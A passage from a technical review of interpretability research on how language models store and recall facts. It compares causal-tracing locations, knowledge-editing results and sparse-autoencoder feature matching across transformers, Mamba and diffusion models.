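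An earlier experiment shows that models can follow the same capacity law while storing facts in different places. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies and calculated how much information they had stored. After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, models with the GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral designs all stored close to 2 bits per weight, as did models without any MLP modules. In the three-stage account, early MLP modules enrich the subject's vector, which can't happen in a model that has none.

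### When the prompt contradicts the stored fact

A broader test of function is to see what models do when the prompt contradicts a fact they have stored. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (*Memory vs. Context?*, 2026) repeated a 2023 study of this conflict on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. The model can answer Warsaw, from memory, or London, from the prompt.

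As in the original results, larger models gave the memorised answer more often. This was true for all six relations tested, with rank correlations from 0.43 for official languages to 0.81 for book authors and company founders. Part of this trend reflects differences in the models' knowledge. GPT-2 models and Pythia models up to 2.8 billion weights couldn't name the books' authors even without a contradiction, so they had no memorised answer to give.

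The trend with frequency was less general. In 17 of the 31 models, memorised answers were clearly more common for countries that people write about more often. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, frequency made almost no difference. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much text that they learned even rarely mentioned countries well, or that general word frequency is a poor guide to what was in their training data. A simpler possibility for Qwen3-14B is that it gave the memorised answer to at most 2.4% of the prompts in any frequency band, which left little room for a trend. But that can't explain the result for the version before post-training, which gave memorised answers 21 to 32% of the time and also showed no rise with frequency.

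Phrasing mattered more than either trend. With the contradiction unchanged, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer to none of the prompts in question-and-answer form but to 95% of those that continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is". No GPT-2 model's rate of memorised answers varied by more than 16.4 points across the five phrasings. Qwen3-14B and the smallest GPT-2 both nearly always follow the prompt in the question form, but they behave very differently on the other phrasing. A claim that two models resolve such conflicts in the same way therefore needs to specify the wording as well as the facts.

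### Right answers that are not recall

Even a correct answer to a plain prompt may not come from a stored fact. A model that has learned nothing about Angela Merkel could still answer "German" because her name looks German. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) describes this problem in BERT, an early language model. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name.

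To remove such questions from a standard test, they asked BERT which language each part of a person's name was common in. They deleted a question if its correct answer was among BERT's top three replies for either part. This removed 58% of the questions about native language, the relation in the Merkel prompt. This filter and another, which removed questions whose subject contained the answer, lowered the smaller BERT model's average accuracy from 29.2% to 20.2%. The model may not have guessed the answer to every deleted question, since it may both store the fact that Marais spoke French and associate the name with France.

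Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, showed that the distinction affects findings about mechanisms. They examined 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, taken from a dataset used in much of the early work. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on shortcuts such as names, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised.

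They then built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. For exact recall, they used prompts about well-known subjects that the model answered correctly and consistently across paraphrases, and that their filters didn't flag as shortcuts. For shortcuts, they used prompts about invented people, since a model can't have memorised facts about them. For guesswork, they used prompts where the model gave an answer of the right type but changed it when they reworded the prompt.

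Causal tracing gave different results for each set. Only exact recall showed the clear peak that Meng and colleagues had reported in the middle MLP modules at the last subject token. In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to the subject cut the probability of the answer by about 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesswork, but had almost no effect for shortcuts. When Saynova and colleagues mixed the three sets in equal parts, the peak reappeared in the average, although two-thirds of the prompts weren't exact recall. They acknowledge that their filters are imperfect, but the differences are large.

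If two models receive the same prompts, one may recall answers that the other guesses, and their traces will differ even if both use the same mechanism when they do recall a fact. Testing each model only on facts that it recalls exactly avoids this, but then the models are tested on different facts. By the same criteria, Saynova and colleagues found 191 such facts for GPT-2 XL and 601 for Llama 2 13B. Using only the facts that both models recall exactly solves both problems, but that set is small and favours famous subjects.

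### From shared behaviour to a shared mechanism

Suppose that two models do agree on a carefully chosen set of facts. The case for a shared mechanism is then that both learned from similar text, with similar designs and the same goal of predicting the next token, so training probably led them to the same solution. How good this argument is depends on how likely the agreement would be if the mechanisms differed:

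$$\frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{same mechanism})}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{different mechanisms})}$$

Agreement between two models is no evidence that they share a mechanism if models with different mechanisms would agree just as often. On well-known facts the two rates are probably close, because training rewards the right answer however the model produces it. If, say, 95% of pairs with the same mechanism and 90% of pairs with different mechanisms would agree, agreement is only 1.06 times as likely when the mechanism is the same.

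Agreement is better evidence when few mechanisms could produce the behaviour, and limited capacity can reduce the number that could. A model that stores each person's country, plus one rule linking countries to languages, needs less space than one that stores country and language separately for everyone. A small model might therefore come to resemble the country model, with a few stored exceptions such as Kissinger. If two small models both gave the wrong language for people like Kissinger, that would be some evidence that both infer the language from the country. But it wouldn't show where either model stores the country. The facts are mostly arbitrary, so training constrains what a model has to store much more than how it stores it.

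Cognitive scientists have long made a related distinction. As *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) explains, Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and functional architecture. Researchers have found models that solve the same task by different steps, so weak equivalence without strong equivalence does occur in practice.

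*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes a small recurrent network and a second system that compute the same function, so experiments on their inputs and outputs alone can never distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gave the same odds after about four trials. Likewise, no prompt can distinguish the country model from its padded copy, but patching their layers would.

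## Sameness of location

Patching can distinguish the country model from its padded copy because it shows which parts of a network an answer depends on. To say that two networks depend on the same parts, a researcher needs to describe those parts in terms that apply to both networks. Studies of fact recall use four kinds of description, usually in combination.

- The *module type* is the kind of part, such as an attention module or an MLP module.
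- The *absolute layer* is the layer's number, counted from the input.
- The *relative depth* is that number divided by the number of layers in the model.
- The *token position* is the place in the prompt where the part acts, such as the last subject token.

Two models can match in absolute layer but differ in relative depth, or the reverse. Suppose that restoring the MLP output at "Merkel" has its largest effect in layer 15 of a 48-layer model. If the effect also peaks in layer 15 of a 28-layer model, the absolute layers match, but the relative depths are 31% and 54%. If it peaks in layer 9 of the second model instead, the relative depths are close, at 31% and 32%, but the layers are six apart. The choice between the two measures comes up often, because GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, GPT-J has 28, and the Qwen2.5 family includes models of both depths.

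Absolute layer is the better measure of location if models of every depth use their first few layers to join the pieces of a name. If deeper models instead spread this work over more layers, relative depth is better.

Differences in depth can also distort the experiments. One layer's effect is often small, so researchers usually restore or block several neighbouring layers together. A window of five layers covers 10% of a 48-layer model, 18% of a 28-layer model and 31% of a 16-layer model. Blocking the same number of layers therefore removes a larger share of a shallower model, which can make it look more dependent on the type of module being blocked.

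Location also varies within a single model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports causal traces for three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, with the peak in layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording. Since rewording a sentence can move the peak by eight layers, a gap of that size between two models is weak evidence that the models differ unless both received the same prompts. A model may also have several layer paths to one fact, as Hochman and colleagues found in Llama and Qwen3.

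### Attention and MLP modules in Qwen

Choe and colleagues made the largest comparison of locations so far. They tested 17 models: five GPT models, three LLaMA models, five Qwen2.5 models, and four DeepSeek-R1 "distillations", which are Qwen or LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its R1 model. The prompts were 100 factual sentences that the models completed correctly, taken from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test edits to a model's knowledge. Choe and colleagues concentrated on the last subject token and used three interventions, which gave conflicting results.

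The restoration test used causal tracing on one type of module at a time. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the early MLP modules had large effects. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek distillation based on it, the early attention modules stood out, with the effect concentrated around the fourth layer.

To sever a module type, they restored the whole vector at the last subject token but held modules of that type in their corrupted state, as Meng and colleagues had done with GPT-2 XL. If the restored vector then has less effect on the answer, some of that effect must normally pass through those modules. The table shows how much of the effect disappeared when they severed each module type in the layers where its contribution was most concentrated.

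| Model | Layers | Loss when severing attention | Loss when severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16 | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, all four models depend mainly on MLP modules, and Qwen depends on attention less than GPT-2 XL does.

In a knockout experiment, they set the output of one module type to zero at the last subject token, five layers at a time. They then counted subject-related words among the 50 top-scoring tokens, as Geva and colleagues had done, but a token only had to be close in meaning to a word from the Wikipedia paragraphs. They measured closeness with a second language model, on a scale where 1 means identical, and set the threshold at 0.7. "Combat" and "fight" passed at 0.71, while "movie" and "cinema" failed at 0.68. Zeroing early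 MLP modules greatly reduced the count in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. Zeroing early attention modules also greatly reduced it in the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

Choe and colleagues argue that severing is the misleading test because information can get around a severed attention layer by other paths, so severing underestimates what attention contributes. They may be right, but all three results could also be correct. Early attention in Qwen might add something to the vector at "Merkel" that the MLP modules need before they can look up her attributes. Restoring the attention output would then help by supplying the missing input, and zeroing it would do harm. Severing attention after restoring the whole vector would make little difference, because the vector would already contain what attention had added. Severing the MLP modules would stop the lookup itself. If so, Qwen depends on early attention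 but doesn't store its facts there.

The knockout test counts words associated with the subject, whereas restoration and severing measure the probability of the right answer. A knockout could therefore remove most of the words a model associates with Merkel, and the model could still answer "German".

The other 13 models don't divide neatly by family. Unlike the other GPT models, GPT-2 Large showed a strong effect of early attention under restoration. LLaMA-3.2-3B showed no clear effect of attention under restoration, but its count of related words dropped when Choe and colleagues blocked early attention. Under knockout, the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek distillation of Qwen gave inconsistent results, and both module types mattered in the 14-billion-weight one. Both also mattered under restoration in the Qwen family as a whole.

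The distillations mostly resembled the models they came from. The one based on LLaMA relied on early MLP modules, as LLaMA did. This suggests that further training largely preserves the location of fact recall, but it also means that the Qwen and DeepSeek results aren't independent evidence.

Later traces of Qwen2.5-7B support a smaller difference between the families. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, traced the model on 1,000 prompts and found that attention had its strongest effect in roughly the first five layers, while MLP modules had theirs in the middle layers at the last subject token. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced the instruction-tuned version and described the MLP site as primary and the early attention site as secondary. So Qwen seems to have the usual MLP site plus a contribution from early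 attention.

Even the extra contribution may not be unique to Qwen. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that both attention and MLP modules mattered in the early layers of every language model it tested. In LLaVA models, which add image input to an existing language model, only the later site, at the end of the prompt, was active when the subject appeared in a picture. Whether a model uses its early site can therefore depend on whether the subject appears as text or an image.

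Choe and colleagues looked for the cause of the difference between families but didn't find it. They tested whether Qwen needs attention to combine the several tokens of a long name by making 100 new prompts with single-token subjects, and the difference remained. They then compared the models' designs, which didn't reveal the cause either.

- **MLP width.** The MLP modules of Qwen2.5-1.5B have 8,960 hidden units. GPT-2 XL has fewer (6,400) and LLaMA-3.1-8B has more (14,336), but both of those models rely on MLP modules.
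- **Number of heads.** Qwen2.5-1.5B has 336 attention heads in total and Qwen2.5-14B has 1,920. GPT-2 XL, with 1,200, lies between them but behaves differently from both.
- **Vocabulary.** LLaMA's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is closer in size to Qwen's 152,000 than to GPT-2's 50,000, but LLaMA behaves more like GPT-2.
- **Type of attention.** LLaMA and Qwen both use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their computation.

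They suspect that several design choices interact with each other and with training, but they can't separate these influences because the model families they compared differ in all of them at once.

### Grouped-query attention and the first layer

Grouped-query attention may still affect how many heads a model relies on, even if it doesn't explain the balance between attention and MLP modules. In standard attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. The query at "is" represents what the head is looking for, the keys represent what each available position has to offer, and the values are what the head copies. In grouped-query attention, several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. If a layer has $h$ query heads and $n$ key-value heads, each key-value head serves $r = h/n$ query heads, and query head $i$ computes

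$$\text{Attn}_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}$$

where $d$ is the length of a query vector, $\lfloor i/r \rfloor$ is $i/r$ rounded down, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two key-value heads per layer, so query heads 0 to 5 share one key-value head and query heads 6 to 11 share the other.

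Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Qwen2.5 models with three Pythia models, which use standard attention. The facts came from a set of 493 with one-token answers. Venkatesh removed heads greedily, one at a time, until a model's accuracy had fallen by 80%. One analysis used all the facts a given model knew, and the other used only the facts that all three models in its family knew (84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen), which were easier.

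| Model | Heads removed, model's own facts | Heads removed, shared facts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 1 |

The contrast is large, but the unit in both columns of heads differs between the two model families. Removing one key-value head from Qwen2.5-1.5B disables six query heads, while removing one head from Pythia disables only that head. Counted in query heads, the 1 against 50 comparison with Pythia-1.4B on shared facts becomes 6 against 50.

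The prompts also differed, with the Pythia models completing sentences and the Qwen models answering questions. Wording can change both what a model answers and where a trace peaks, so some of the contrast may come from the prompts. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also had different training data. Isolating the effect of attention would require two models that differ only in their attention. Venkatesh removed only attention heads, so the experiment can't show how much either family relies on MLP modules.

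Some of the reported figures conflict. Venkatesh lists one head for Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results table but writes in the text that breaking its recall took eight. The two head counts for Pythia-6.9B could both be right, since the model knew 357 facts and removing four heads could destroy 80% of them while sparing most of the 84 easy ones. But Venkatesh also reports that removing layer 16 caused 100% damage on the model's own facts, while no single layer caused more than 30% on the shared facts. The shared facts are a subset of the model's own, so these results can't both be true unless the two analyses measured damage differently.

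Removing attention in layer 0, the first layer, lowered accuracy by 97% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 93% in Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 36% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose most important head was in layer 4. Venkatesh attributes these losses to a single key-value head in the text, but says in the description of the table that all the heads in the layer were removed. Either way, the location differs from the one Choe and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where attention's effect was concentrated around the fourth layer. Both studies point to early attention, but Choe and colleagues restored outputs at the last subject token, while Venkatesh removed heads at every position.

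The layer-0 head might not be doing anything specific to facts, and removing it may simply break the model. Venkatesh also tested how well the models keep track of names. In one example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands someone a mango, so the next word should be "Mary". The model can find that answer in the prompt without recalling any fact. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the head whose removal did the most damage on this task was also in layer 0, and it belonged to the same key-value group as the most damaging head for facts.

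As a control, Venkatesh removed random middle-layer heads on this name-tracking task and saw no damage. This shows that most heads are dispensable, but not that the layer-0 head has a specific function, because every later layer builds on the output of layer 0. A better control would be to remove the layer-0 head and check whether the model can still predict ordinary text.

Other experiments make general damage plausible. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) reports that skipping attention from the bottom layers upwards severely harmed performance, while skipping it only in higher layers did much less harm, and on some tasks none. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that removing one piece of an attention module's output essentially destroyed a model's performance on the example studied, while removing the module's other relevant pieces only lowered the probability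 of the right token from 0.547 to 0.498. The suggested reason is that the first piece sets the typical size of the activations. A head that did this would count as part of the location of fact recall if location included everything an answer depends on. To exclude it, researchers have to compare the damage to recall with the damage to other tasks.

### Models without attention heads or MLP modules

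All the models compared so far at least have the same kinds of module. Mamba, a family of language models that appeared in 2023, has neither attention heads nor separate MLP modules. It reads the prompt from left to right and carries information forward in a running memory. Each layer updates the residual stream once:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + W_o^{(l)}\left(s_i^{(l)} \otimes g_i^{(l)}\right)$$

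Here $s$ brings in information from earlier tokens through the memory. The gate $g$ depends only on the vector at the current position and controls how much of each entry of $s$ gets through. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying entry by entry, and the matrix $W_o$ turns the result into the layer's output.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They used 400 facts and corrupted each prompt by swapping its subject, so that "Michael Jordan", for example, became "Pelé" and the answer changed from basketball to soccer. In Mamba, as in transformers, restoring the residual stream had strong effects at the last subject token in the early-to-middle layers and at the last prompt token in later layers.

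The match was weaker for individual parts. The memory output $s$ had strong effects only at the end of the prompt, much like attention in a transformer. But no part of Mamba behaved like a transformer's MLP modules, which have strong effects at the subject and none at the end. The gate came closest, but its effects were very weak. Sen Sharma and colleagues also severed the parts one at a time at the last subject token. Severing any of the three reduced the effect, and severing the layer's whole output reduced it most.

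They also tested whether a linear map (plus a constant), fitted to five examples per relation, could predict each model's answers from its subject vectors. The map reproduced more than half of the model's answers for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. This is another similarity between the models, but it concerns the form of the information, not its location.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, compared more closely how information moves between tokens. In Mamba, the influence of one token on a later one can be written as a single number, similar to an attention weight, that depends on both tokens and on how much the memory has faded between them. Setting this number to zero blocks that path, as attention knockout does in a transformer. They blocked paths in nine layers at a time on 672 facts that all the models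 answered correctly, and compared the models by relative depth.

In both GPT-2 and Mamba, blocking the path from the subject to the last token did the most harm in the later-middle layers. But blocking the words that express the relation did harm in the earliest layers of GPT-2 and only in the later layers of Mamba. Unlike Mamba, GPT-2 also depended heavily on the first token of the prompt. Llama 3 and Mistral, two other transformer families, resembled GPT-2 in most of these respects.

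The two Mamba studies seem to disagree about the relation, possibly because they blocked different paths. Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked information from the words outside the subject to all later tokens, and found that doing this in early-to-middle layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 50%. Endy and colleagues blocked only the flow to the last token. Mamba may therefore pass information about the relation to intermediate tokens in earlier layers and to the last token in later ones.

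Endy and colleagues also separated the memory's features by how quickly they fade. Blocking the slowest-fading third on the path from the subject did almost as much harm as blocking them all, while blocking the fastest-fading third had little effect. When they blocked the flow of information from the last token to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1. They couldn't explain this, but it shows that a knockout can do more than remove information.

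Whether Mamba recalls facts in "the same place" as a transformer depends on which of the four descriptions one uses. The token positions match, and so does the relative depth at which information about the subject reaches the last token. The depth at which information about the relation reaches that token doesn't match. Researchers can't match module types by name, but they could pair parts by which token positions they use. Mamba's memory would then correspond to attention, because both bring in information from earlier tokens, and the gate would correspond to the MLP module, because both use only the current position. The patching results support the first pairing but not the second.

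Module type is also becoming less clear within transformers. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) examined a Qwen model with six layers of full attention and 18 layers of linear attention, a variant that needs less computation. On a broad multiple-choice test where guessing scores 0.25, the model scored 0.489 intact, 0.250 without linear attention, and 0.214 without full attention. A claim about "the attention modules" of such a model needs to specify which kind.

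Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that Mamba and transformers recall facts at the same token position because both read from left to right. A model that reads in this order can first identify the subject at the end of its name, so it is useful for any such model to look up the subject there. If that is right, finding recall at "Merkel" in two models is weak evidence of deeper similarity, because almost every left-to-right model would recall facts there.

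Masked diffusion models can test whether this location depends on reading from left to right. They learn to fill in hidden tokens, and every position can read the tokens both before and after it. Park and Jo traced two of them, LLaDA and Dream, and found the main early site in the usual place, the early-to-middle MLP modules at the last subject token. Dream might have inherited the site from Qwen2.5, the left-to-right model whose weights it started from, but LLaDA was trained from scratch. Reading from left to right therefore can't be the only reason for this location. The site was weaker than in ordinary models. On facts where the models were about equally confident, the peak effect in LLaDA was 18 to 57% of the peak in LLaMA-3, which suggests that LLaDA spreads recall more widely.

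Two models can recall a fact in the same place but through different steps. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found that attention in LLaDA's first layer carries the wording of the relation to the subject's position. When they let the subject's tokens attend only to the relation's words in that layer, 84% of the layer's effect remained. The MLP modules in layers 1 to 8 then look up the fact using the subject and relation together. A left-to-right model could do this only when the relation comes before the subject. Given "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", such a model has to look up Merkel's attributes first and select the mother tongue later.

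### Tracing a fact and editing it

Researchers often trace a fact because they want to change it. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing alongside an editing method, ROME, which treats the output matrix of an MLP module as a table that maps keys to values. The key is the module's internal vector at the last subject token, and the value is what the module adds to the residual stream. For example, ROME can make a small change to the matrix so that the key for "Merkel" maps to a new value that makes the model answer "Polish".

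It seems natural to edit the layer where the trace is strongest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J with 652 CounterFact facts that the model knew. They traced each fact and then edited it at several different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

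An edit that raised "Polish" from 0.02 to 0.99 would score 0.99.

The strength of a fact's trace barely helped predict how well an edit would work. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding trace strength raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in GPT-J, stronger traces were associated with slightly worse edits (correlation −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

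Tracing contributed little partly because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation within most layers for the trace to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for the trace to explain, yet the trace never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The trace added most when the task closely copied causal tracing, with noise on the subject and the original answer as the target.

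They offer a hypothesis to explain the gap: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer can override what other layers add, because they all write to the same residual stream. Tracing finds the layers that carry information about a fact, which need not be the layers where an edit can override it. The engineer who wants to change what a model says about Merkel by editing one layer therefore needs more than a trace to choose that layer.

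The same gap affects comparisons between models. Two models may carry a fact in different places even if edits work best in the same layer of both, and their traces may match even if the best layers for editing differ. Sen Sharma and colleagues found a similar gap in Mamba. Of the three matrices they edited with ROME, $W_o$ gave the best results, although the gate's matrix had looked the most promising because the gate's effect, like an MLP module's, was mostly at the subject. Edits to all three matrices succeeded across a range of early and middle layers.

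Later results add some detail but do not close the gap. Park and Jo edited every window of four neighbouring layers in four models and compared how well the edits worked with the average traces. In LLaDA, the two had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the trace had faded.

The result for LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether a fact's own trace predicts how well an edit to that fact will work. An average trace may indicate which layers are generally good to edit even if individual traces don't predict the success of individual edits. The best windows for editing also varied between models: layers 1 to 4 in LLaMA-3, 4 to 7 in LLaDA and Dream, and 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5. Dream and Qwen2.5 have the same number of layers, and Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights, so even closely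 related models can differ in where edits work best.

Choe and colleagues inferred from their traces that edits to Qwen models should target attention modules more than MLP modules. Liu and colleagues edited both types in proportion to their traced effects and reported better results than from editing MLP modules alone. Their result supports editing both, but it doesn't show that attention stores the facts, because edits can succeed even where the trace is weak. Editing attention also isn't always necessary, since Park and Jo changed only MLP modules in Qwen2.5-7B and all 500 of their test edits produced the new answer.

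## Sameness of features

Two models can look up a fact at the same token and in the same layer and still represent different things there, as the direct and country models do. We can't check this just by finding the direction that encodes "German politician" in one model and looking for the same direction in the other. The vectors may have different numbers of entries (512 in Pythia-70m and 768 in Mamba-130m). Even when the numbers match, the seventeenth entry in one model has no particular connection to the seventeenth in the other.

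### The rotated copy

It is possible to change every direction in a model's residual stream without changing anything the model does. Take a transformer and a rotation matrix $R$, so that $R^\top R = I$. Apply the rotation in every matrix that writes to the residual stream and undo it in every matrix that reads from it:

$$W'_{\text{write}} = R\,W_{\text{write}}, \qquad W'_{\text{read}} = W_{\text{read}}\,R^\top$$

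The writing matrices are the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output matrices of the attention and MLP modules. The reading matrices are the input matrices of those modules and the final matrix that turns the last vector into scores for the next token. The copy starts with the vector $h' = Rh$, so a reading matrix gives

$$W'_{\text{read}}\,h' = W_{\text{read}}R^\top R\,h = W_{\text{read}}\,h$$

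Every head therefore computes the same queries, keys and values as in the original, and every MLP hidden unit has the same value. Each module's contribution to the stream is $R$ times its original contribution, so $h' = Rh$ holds at every later layer, and the final scores are identical.

The derivation so far leaves out normalisation, which rescales the vector before each module reads it. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by its own learned gain. A rotation preserves the vector's length, so the divisor stays the same, but it mixes the entries that the gains apply to. We can correct for this by multiplying the gains into the reading matrix before rotating, so that $W'_{\text{read}} = W_{\text{read}}\,\text{diag}(g)\,R^\top$, and setting the gains in the copy to 1.

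GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which, unlike RMSNorm, subtracts the average of the entries and adds a learned bias. Subtracting the average is linear, so it can be built into the writing matrices, and the bias can be moved into the next module. The copy can then use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm.

In two dimensions, suppose the direction for "German politician" is $(1, 0)$ and Merkel's vector is $(3, 1)$. A module that reads this direction gets 3. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives a direction of $(0, 1)$ and a Merkel vector of $(-1, 3)$, and a module that reads the rotated direction still gets 3. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a direction and its randomly rotated version is typically about 0.04 in absolute value, so comparing the two models entry by entry would suggest that they had nothing in common.

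The hidden neurons of an MLP module can be renumbered but not rotated in this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Researchers could therefore try to match neurons one by one between models, but most don't seem to have a counterpart. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that only 1 to 5% of neurons recurred between transformers trained from different random seeds.

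### Ways of matching features

Researchers can't compare raw directions between models, so they need either evidence that doesn't depend on the coordinates or a way to translate one model's coordinates into the other's. They have four main methods.

| Method | What counts as a match | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Correlating activations on shared text | Two features are active on the same tokens, to a similar degree | Properties that usually occur together look like one property |
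| Matching sparse-autoencoder features | Two dictionary entries are active together, or point the same way | The result depends on the autoencoders as well as the models |
| Fitting a linear map between the models | The map sends a direction in one model to the corresponding direction in the other | The map can pair different properties that occur together |
| Transferring a direction | Adding the translated direction changes the second model's output as the original changed the first's | Different features can have the same effect |

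A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The encoder, with weights $w_i$ and biases $b_i$, computes how active feature $i$ is. The decoder direction $d_i$ is what that feature contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training favors accurate reconstructions that use few features, in the hope that each feature will represent one property. A researcher who trains an autoencoder on each model can correlate the features' activations even if the models use different coordinates. Comparing decoder directions makes sense only if the models share coordinates or the researcher has aligned them first.

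The third method does the aligning. If the rows of $A$ and $B$ are the two models' vectors for the same tokens, the best rotation is

$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \lVert AO - B \rVert_F$$

which statisticians call the orthogonal Procrustes solution. Models of different widths need a more general linear or affine map.

Such a map could make the direct and country models look more alike than they are. Whenever the country model represents Germany, the direct model usually represents German, so the best map from one to the other will probably send the Germany direction to the German direction. The causal test could then succeed too. Replacing Germany with France makes the country model answer "French", and the translated change would replace German with French in the direct model, which would then also answer "French". Only prompts about people like Kissinger would expose the difference, so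 a good comparison needs prompts in which the country and the language don't match, as well as a causal test.

### Sparse-autoencoder features in Mamba and Pythia

Wang and colleagues made one of the first such comparisons between designs, using Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Both models were trained on the same text collection, the Pile, and use the same tokenizer. Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They then ran both models on a million tokens of web text and matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most.

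These best correlations averaged 0.74. For comparison, matching Pythia with another Pythia model trained from a different seed gave 0.76, and matching two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model gave 0.81. So changing the design lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. The same calculation on individual neurons showed almost no similarity between Mamba and Pythia. Features also tended to match at the same relative depth. For example, a feature from layer 6 of Pythia usually matched one near layer 12 of Mamba.

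The comparison slightly favours Mamba, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so has about 590,000 candidate partners, against about 295,000 in the second Pythia model. The best match from a larger set of candidates tends to score higher. The method can also match several Pythia features to the same partner.

A bigger problem for fact recall is that the features that match best are mostly very simple. More than 30% of the Pythia features had a match with a correlation above 0.95, but Wang and colleagues found that pairs with correlations close to 1 mostly responded to something like a single word, a prefix or a punctuation mark. More complex features mostly had best correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A feature for German politicians would belong to this second group, where the two features in a pair may share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples.

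A more recent comparison reached a much stronger conclusion. Nagaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Mamba-130m with Pythia-70m and reported that 99.98% of Mamba's features aligned strongly with a Pythia feature. They took one middle layer from each model, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia, and ran both on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They counted a feature as active whenever its value was above zero and measured overlap with the Jaccard index:

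$$J = \frac{\text{tokens on which both features are active}}{\text{tokens on which at least one is active}}$$

Of the 12,288 Mamba features, 12,285 counted as aligned, meaning that their best partner had $J$ above 0.35. But 0.35 is not a strong match. If two features are active equally often, each shares only about 52% of its active tokens with the other. The best match in the whole study scored 0.41, or 58% by the same calculation, so a threshold of 0.5 would have counted no features as aligned. Nagaraj and colleagues chose 0.35 after seeing that all the scores fell between 0.23 and 0.41, and they acknowledge that the threshold only describes their data.

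There is also no baseline for how much overlap chance would produce, and it could be a lot. Suppose one Pythia feature were active on every token. Its overlap with any Mamba feature would equal the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature was active. If the Mamba features were each active on 35 to 41% of tokens, all of them would count as aligned even though the Pythia feature didn't distinguish between tokens. The overlap scores alone can't rule this out. A suitable baseline would come from shifting one model's activations along the text, so that each feature kept its overall frequency but lost its connection to particular words, and then searching for the best matches again.

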